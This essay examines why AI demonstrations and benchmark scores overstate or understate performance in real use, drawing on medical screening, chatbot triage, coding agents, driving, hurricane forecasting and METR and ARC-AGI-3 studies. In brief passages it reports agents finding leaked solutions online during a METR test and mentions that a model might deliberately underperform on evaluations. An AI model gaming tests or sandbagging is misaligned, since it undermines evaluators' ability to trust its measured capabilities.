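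The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's engineers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images too poor to read safely. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. A patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours.

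The model read the images well, although writers often describe this case as a plain failure of AI. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured its accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine sites in the Thai national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It detected 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and had an almost identical false-alarm rate.

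A system can be highly accurate and still reject many images, because its accuracy is measured only on the images it accepts. If it rejects 21 of every 100 images and reads 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct answer for about 75. A laboratory with good photographs would hardly notice this gap, but in a clinic each rejection means that someone has to make another trip.

Part of the remedy was to change the procedure rather than the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google had eye specialists look at rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede told the magazine that with the tool "she's unstoppable".

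### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe their case in words, and may not know which details matter. Bean and colleagues measured the effect in a randomised study published in February 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were current in late 2024, on written scenarios covering ten medical conditions. Working alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios. The researchers then gave scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, who were randomly assigned to use either one of the models or any method they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that people using the models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

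That is a deployment gap of more than 60 points. The gap was much smaller, about 12 points, for the decision that matters most to a patient's safety, which is whether to stay at home, call a doctor or go to hospital. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone recommended the right action about 56% of the time, and people using them chose it about 44% of the time. This gap is smaller mainly because the models alone were not very good at the task.

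Most of the volunteers without a chatbot used a search engine, and more than 40% of those who did named the right condition. Volunteers with a chatbot did worse on that measure, so the uplift was negative.

Some of the models' answers were wrong or misleading, but the larger problem was the conversation. People gave details slowly, left some out, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having "the worst headache ever" and was correctly told to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

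These volunteers were acting out a written case, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models are also two years old, and newer ones might be better at drawing out a full story. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested for this skill in models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, checking among other things whether each one asked the key questions first. The trial by Bean and colleagues doesn't show how current chatbots would do, but it does show that a score from complete, well-written cases can be almost useless for predicting what an untrained user will get.

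A badly designed test can also exaggerate failure. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined how the required answer format affects such results. On a single case, changing only the format could move a model's score between 0% and 100%. The paper does not conclude that the models are safe in natural conversation, but its results suggest that a critic's reported failure rate needs the same scrutiny as a company's reported success rate.

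### Software agents

Programming should be a favourable setting for AI, since a user can run the code and see whether it works. The start-up Cognition promoted its agent Devin as an AI software engineer and put it on general sale in December 2024. Researchers at the AI laboratory Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over a month, including building new projects, doing research and changing existing code. Their report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), lists 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 unclear results.

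Two of the three successes were the first tasks Answer.AI's researchers tried. If they had stopped there, they would have had a demonstration as good as the company's own. Only one of the other 18 tasks clearly succeeded. A tool that fails at most tasks can still be worth having if the user knows which ones to give it, but the researchers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which would work. They also lost a lot of time trying to rescue attempts that were going wrong.

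An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, had a similar start. In *Testing Devin* (2024), he reported that Devin completed only the simplest of ten tasks and partly succeeded at one other, at a total cost of $212. Four months later he was paying for Devin to work on his personal projects as well. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns and calls the monthly $500 a good investment, although Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex. Devin may have improved, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it and how to check the results. His reports don't distinguish between these explanations, and both are common reasons a disappointing product becomes useful.

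In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, announced a much more ambitious project, in which hundreds of agents had worked together on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. The chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). A programmer who writes as embedding-shapes then went through the project's public history and could not find a single version that compiled cleanly, meaning that the code could not be turned into a program that runs, according to *Cursor implied success without evidence* (2026).

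Within days the blogger and programmer Simon Willison had tried the browser and published screenshots. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) interviewed the engineer behind it about what it could do. So Truell's modest phrase had some basis, but readers couldn't tell from the headline figures, which counted agents and lines of code, whether a web page would load.

The critic then directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, to write another browser, which took three days and 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The new browser displayed ordinary web pages, and Willison (2026) installed it, ran it on his own blog and called it "really impressive" in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. This happened within two weeks of the first dispute, so that dispute had not shown that agents were unable to build a browser.

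The strongest software success on record from 2026 is the translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days under his supervision. Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and that he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

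Sumner therefore had a strong incentive to present the project well, but outsiders could check whether anyone was relying on the result. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer and found version 1.4.0 of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new code was running on millions of devices. Anthropic's customers used Claude Code every day, so a serious fault in the translation would quickly have become a problem for Anthropic. As of 19 July, however, Bun's other users could get the Rust version only as a preview release.

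That is good evidence that the translation worked in routine use for its first weeks, but it cannot show how many bugs the new code has or whether programmers will find it easy to maintain. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was not a neutral observer either. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalled that Sumner's early habit of moving fast had produced mediocre engineering. This is a criticism of Sumner, not a test of the Rust code.

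With a translation, unlike a new browser, the old program also shows what the new one should do with any input, so an engineer can run both and compare the results. The Bun translation is therefore poor evidence that agents can do equally well when nobody has yet decided what the program should do.

### Driving

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (98%). A computer program found the road ahead in video images and turned the wheel. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*, so the 98% covers only steering.

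Pomerleau did not claim that driverless cars were about to arrive. Carnegie Mellon University (2015) quotes him recalling that the team had thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Twenty years after the trip, he thought a commercial vehicle was still five or ten years off. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, announced its first million miles without a human driver in *First million rider-only miles* (2023), more than 27 years after the trip.

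By the end of June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, regardless of who was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The 82% is 841 fewer crashes, which implies Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

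Waymo made these calculations itself, but it has to report its crashes to federal authorities, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz. The record is strong evidence that the cars are competent enough to deploy in those places. It is much weaker evidence about how they would handle a mountain road in a snowstorm, which Waymo doesn't have to test because it chooses where to offer the service.

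Driverless cars did eventually work, but decades after the 1995 trip. It would have been wrong to conclude from the trip that they were nearly ready, or from the long wait that they would never work.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting has an unusually objective test. When a forecaster predicts where a storm will be in three days, anyone can measure the error three days later. The US National Hurricane Center has scored its own forecasts this way for many years, so it already had a standard for judging a new AI model from Google DeepMind in 2025. The centre and its partners checked AI models before the centre used any of them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service (2026).

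In the 2025 season, the DeepMind model was the best model at predicting storms' paths and strength in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. These results come from an analysis by James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre, reported in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The model also predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts did. During Hurricane Melissa, it predicted the storm's rapid strengthening and its landfall in Jamaica, and Google DeepMind (2026) credits it with helping the centre make a historic forecast.

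Each season has a limited number of storms, so one good season could be luck. The model did well again in 2026. Up to 6 September, its forecasts of storms' paths had a smaller average error than the official forecasts and those of every other publicly available model, as Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports.

The official forecast is hard to beat because human forecasters write it after looking at all the available models. By 2026 those included DeepMind's, so the model was outperforming experts who could already see its forecast, rather than people working without a model.

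Such a success can be narrow. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' own AI model also beat the official forecasts of storms' paths. But it showed essentially no skill at forecasting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who had seen only its maps might reasonably have trusted it on wind speed. The centre's separate scores for path and strength exposed the weakness.

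### What separates the cases

Task size does not explain the results, because rewriting half a million lines of code is a far bigger job than most of the tasks Devin failed at.

A better explanation is how closely the evidence for a system resembled the work it would do. The hurricane model was tested on real storms, with the data forecasters have at the time, and Waymo's figures come from the service itself. Bun's translated code had to behave like an existing program. Epic, by contrast, had tested its first model partly on cases that doctors had already noticed. Google had trained its system on better photographs than Thai nurses could take. The chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues scored 94.9% when given a complete account of symptoms, which no ordinary user gave them. Watson's quiz was even less like an oncologist's work.

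Fast and clear feedback helped as well. A storm reaches land within days, and a program that doesn't compile fails at once, so people can correct mistakes or stop trusting the system. A hospital may need years to learn that a treatment was wrong, and with sepsis, people can disagree even about who had the condition.

This explanation was formed after the fact from a handful of prominent cases, and it does not account for everything. For example, Answer.AI's researchers tried Devin on real work with quick feedback and still could not say why it succeeded at one task and failed at a similar one.

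The failure of one product is only weak evidence about its successor. Epic's second model used a different method from the first and was tuned locally, so the first model's 2021 results were a poor reason for a hospital to turn it down. The earlier failure was more useful as a guide to testing, because once researchers thought the first model might be picking up on doctors' own suspicions, they knew to check the second for the same problem. But the second model's improvements don't help organisations that still use the first. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first model, and 95 were using the second.

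## Why can a good demonstration predict routine use so badly?

The invoice agent's promotional film was genuine, yet customers got correct results on only half their invoices. A company can mislead viewers without faking anything by showing its best attempt, choosing easy cases or having staff help off camera. Test scores can also mislead, because the questions may have leaked into the model's training data, the score may measure something other than what users need, or users may work differently from the testers.

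### Showing the best run

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt at a task with probability *p*, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is:

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success (*p* = 0.6), the chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@k, with *k* = 10) is 99.99%, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^k) is 0.6%. A film crew that can shoot ten takes is therefore almost certain to get a good one, while a customer with ten invoices has less than a 1% chance of seeing them all handled correctly. Some attackers, like the film crew, need only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure for them.

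The best of ten takes is also very weak evidence about *p*. An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time would still produce at least one good take 89% of the time, so a viewer of the finished film can hardly tell it from the agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If the company had to broadcast a single attempt live, the better agent would be three times as likely to succeed, so a success would be much stronger evidence of a high *p*.

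The formulas hold only if every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, retrying changes nothing, and its pass@10 and pass^10, averaged over all the tasks, are both 50%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same single-try score, but its pass@10 would be 99.9% and its pass^10 would be 0.1%. Customers could work with the first agent if they could learn which tasks it fails. A tester has to run the same tasks several times to tell the two agents apart.

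*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% on a stricter score. That score is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

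GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers to a question right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so for 92.4% of questions, so its errors must be concentrated on a few of them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this stricter score came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

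Users would still struggle to learn which questions to avoid. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four variants, it usually made them on only one variant. Someone who had watched it answer the other three correctly would have had no reason to expect a failure on the fourth.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday questions. Individuals working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try. The researchers did not measure how often a person would be right 16 times out of 16.

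### Choosing easier and cleaner cases

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls AI models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A presenter can therefore honestly demonstrate a task that a model does well, even though the model fails at a similar one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this unevenness in the coding agents that its researchers use. OpenAI estimates that the agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both are technical jobs at the same company, yet a demonstration of the monitoring would suggest a success rate for the coding about three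 times as high as OpenAI's estimate.

Test designers also tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, based on how long the task takes human experts. Horizons have grown very quickly, mostly on tasks with a clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

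Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times as long when inferred from benchmark scores as when inferred from OpenAI's internal data on ordinary research work. The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The ratio is probably a poor measure of how much messy work slows agents down, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figure from a general index of scores, and some of the tasks that researchers give to agents may be impossible for anyone. He lists both objections himself. Long horizons are also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

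Ordinary jobs are often longer than demonstrations. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. A 20-step job with a 98% chance of success at each step succeeds about 67% of the time.

| Success on each step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
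| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that can catch its own mistakes will do better than this. If it fixes half of them, its effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step jobs instead of 67%. Programming agents can often catch mistakes by running their code.

Task length also isn't the only reason agents fail. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the 50% figure would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, so GPT-5 must have failed some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

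Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that in his experience each nine takes about the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

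On Karpathy's account, a team whose product needs three nines (99.9% reliability) has done a third of the work when its demonstration succeeds 90% of the time. The remaining two thirds will raise the success rate by less than ten percentage points, although it will cut failures from one in 10 to one in 1,000. This rule of thumb comes from one engineer's experience with self-driving cars, and other products may be easier or harder to improve, but it explains how a system can look almost finished for years.

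### Helping out of sight

People can help an agent while it works. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's data that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention. EconoTimes reports that agents completed 35% of tasks in that range without help in October. If the two figures cover the same tasks, agents and people together completed more than 70% of them, so anyone who saw only the finished work could credit the agents with twice the success rate they had on their own. The success figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

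People can also help an agent before it starts. When METR tested an agent on real programming tasks in 2025, its staff first built and checked a working software environment for each task so the agent would not have to install anything. This made the comparison with human programmers fair, since they already had a working environment. A customer without one would have to set it up or leave the agent to do so.

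A company may still be delighted with an agent that needs ten minutes of help to complete a day's work, but the buyer needs to know how much help the agent received and how skilled the helper was.

### Leaking the test questions

Models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and can solve a share *a* of the remaining questions, it will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that has memorised 20% of the answers and can solve half of the rest scores 60%, although its real ability is 50%. The same amount of memorisation would add only two points to the score of a model with an ability of 90%, so memorisation narrows the gap between the scores of weak and strong models.

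SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, is vulnerable to leaks because its 500 tasks come from real open-source projects whose solutions are public. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that leaked answers and flaws in the test's design made it less useful for measuring progress among the best models, according to Tessl, a company that sells programming tools.

An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the test. In METR's 2025 experiment, agents several times found the human programmer's solution on the website that hosted the project. METR excluded those runs, but only because its staff had read the agents' work and noticed.

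Test designers can keep questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544. They can also alter the details of a familiar question. In about 8% of the wrong answers in that study, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise.

### Scoring a proxy

Automatic tests check whether code produces the right output. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own tests and documentation. METR has compared the two standards twice.

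The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

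This was a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

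Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough to merge.

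METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The studies show a large deployment gap if we read the automatic score as the share of tasks an agent can finish, but they don't establish how much of that gap better elicitation would close.

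A proxy can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, and these tests may reject others that work. When METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the automatic tests, they found valid changes for only one of 27 tasks. So on SWE-bench Verified, the tests wrongly accepted far more code than they wrongly rejected.

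### Changing the users and the workflow

People who give demonstrations usually know which instructions work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the instructions change. They ran agents built on 15 models through two sets of tasks, one simulating airline customer service and the other combining web research with file work. They repeated each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed the format of the data.

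Most agents handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Customers will phrase requests in far more ways than a presenter does, and they can't be expected to find the best wording by trial and error.

Workflow also determines how serious a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. This helps explain how programming assistants became popular while still making many mistakes.

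Checking and repairing an agent's work takes time. METR's staff estimated that the 15 submissions they reviewed in 2025 would need an average of 42 minutes of repairs each. That is about half the time the tasks had originally taken, but it excludes the time needed to write the instructions and find out what was wrong, so the agent would save less work than the estimate suggests. In a separate METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Newer tools may well have reversed that result, but it still shows that a tool can do well on a test without making its users faster. Similarly, Google's eye-screening model read images accurately, but Thai clinics struggled to use it.

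### Does reliability improve as models become more capable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only at the limit, where a model always succeeds and is therefore perfectly consistent. Below that limit, two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are, so reliability needs to be measured separately.

They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, while accuracy had improved much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the more open-ended research tasks. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, but were not much more consistent from one run to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

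This result depends partly on how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The measure is meant to separate consistency from accuracy, and it does. But when an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency falls from 1 to 0, although most customers would prefer the improved agent. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from models starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time.

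Measures that count only success give different results. Kelly and colleagues tested an older and a newer version of each of four models, all at high reasoning settings. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were wrong, and the chance of at least one error in the 16 answers that the stricter score requires.

| Older and newer version | Wrong on a single try | At least one error in 16 |
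|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2% → 2.2% | 16.6% → 7.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.9% → 2.7% | 20.9% → 13.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 50.3% → 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash | 16.2% → 12.9% | 55.3% → 43.2% |

The single-try error rate fell by between 20% and 54%, and the chance of at least one error in 16 answers fell by between 22% and 54%. On short questions, at least, consistency has improved about as much as accuracy in the newest models.

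The evidence from real work is mixed. METR found that maintainers' approval of AI-written code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI's researchers were not repeating the same tasks, so these figures do not show whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

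So the objection is right that newer models fail less often. The best evidence that consistency lags behind accuracy comes from a study of agents on long, open-ended tasks, and the newest models in it, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those in the table. Even if the lag has since disappeared, an agent with a single-try score of 98% would still fail a 20-step job about one time in three if that score applied to each step and the agent could not correct its mistakes.

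## How far can tests understate what a model can do?

The invoice agent scored 20 points higher in the laboratory once it had a table reader, although its model had not changed. Tests of real models understate what they can do for similar reasons, but by very different amounts. In February, METR (2026) found almost no difference between its own general scaffolds and the specialised ones that AI companies build for programmers. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on a set of puzzle games in one set-up and 98% in another.

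### Ordinary causes of a low score

Many of the reasons tests understate a model's ability are mundane. METR's marking software rejected some correct answers because they contained a stray space or line break. METR found the mistake when it checked tasks on which the companies' scaffolds had done much worse than its own. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist, and METR suspects that the lack of a user confused it.

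A model can also do worse with an elaborate scaffold than with a plain one. In an earlier study, METR (2024) ran GPT-4 with a short prompt and two ways of executing code. GPT-4 did noticeably worse with two open-source scaffolds than with this plain setup.

Some models fail because they run out of budget, which testers usually measure in tokens. Testers can check for this by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used. In METR's 2024 study, the curve was flat by 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. In 2026, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in one scaffold had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but the result barely changed when METR repeated the test with 32 million.

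Refusals also lower a score. Developers can avoid this by testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, trained to comply with every request. A compliant model with good tools may still perform worse than it could after training on the task itself. A model might also underperform deliberately.

### How large the gap has been

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put very different improvements on one scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores 60% with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need 5*C* to reach 60%, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had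 more than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language test, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
| Agent scaffold | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
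| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

The figure for tools comes from Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing to train.

Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. A large gain can also reflect a narrow skill. Making a model bigger is an inefficient way to teach it arithmetic, so giving it a calculator looks equivalent to a great deal of extra training, but the calculator won't help the model write an essay.

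Adapting a model to one of these techniques typically took less than 1% of the computing used in its original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so those shares would come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people could afford to improve such a model than to train one.

In a 2024 study, METR measured the gap directly on 195 moderately easy tasks, mostly in computing and question answering. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model completed 5% of them. OpenAI's further training raised the success rate to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Together, METR's additions raised the rate to 38%.

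The extra 8 points were not statistically significant. Each rate has a margin of error of 6 points, and if the errors are independent, the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points. METR gives reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. But they could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and they had not chosen tasks that resembled dangerous ones, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement.

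The 2026 comparison found even less to gain from a different scaffold. METR measured how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in a basic scaffold and in Claude Code, and did the same for GPT-5 in one of METR's own scaffolds and in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the basic scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. People normally supervise both products, whereas the agents in METR's test worked alone, so the companies' extra engineering may have been meant for supervised work.

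These results are consistent with the large gains of 2023. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training on instructions into their models before release. A tester who receives a finished model therefore has less room to improve the model's performance, at least on the kinds of task its developer had in mind.

### One model, two set-ups

Even a finished model can score far below its best on an unfamiliar kind of task. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with a typical person. People can solve all the games.

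GPT-5.6 Sol had settled a long-standing conjecture in mathematics, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test's standard set-up. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted its oldest part too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the older material summarised instead of deleted, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

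The foundation now reports results for both kinds of set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long the model works before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
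| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the elicitation gap is about 80 points. Spending more on the standard set-up would not have fixed this, because that run already cost more than the adapted one ($38,166 compared with $21,298). At each set-up's best setting, the gap is 37 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted set-up to reach that score. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

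### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A sceptic could object that the result came from the adapted set-up rather than the model. The Next Web made this objection in its headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" is another word for scaffold. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize has defended its standard set-up by arguing that leaving out company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep, which would make deciding what to write down part of the ability being tested.

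But the adapted software contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly, and we would not call an ordinary memory outside help.

Testing a weaker model in similar software helps separate the model's contribution from the software's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept and its history summarised, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a semi-private set. Still, if the software had supplied the ability, the older model would have scored much higher, so Astra deserves some of the credit, contrary to the headline.

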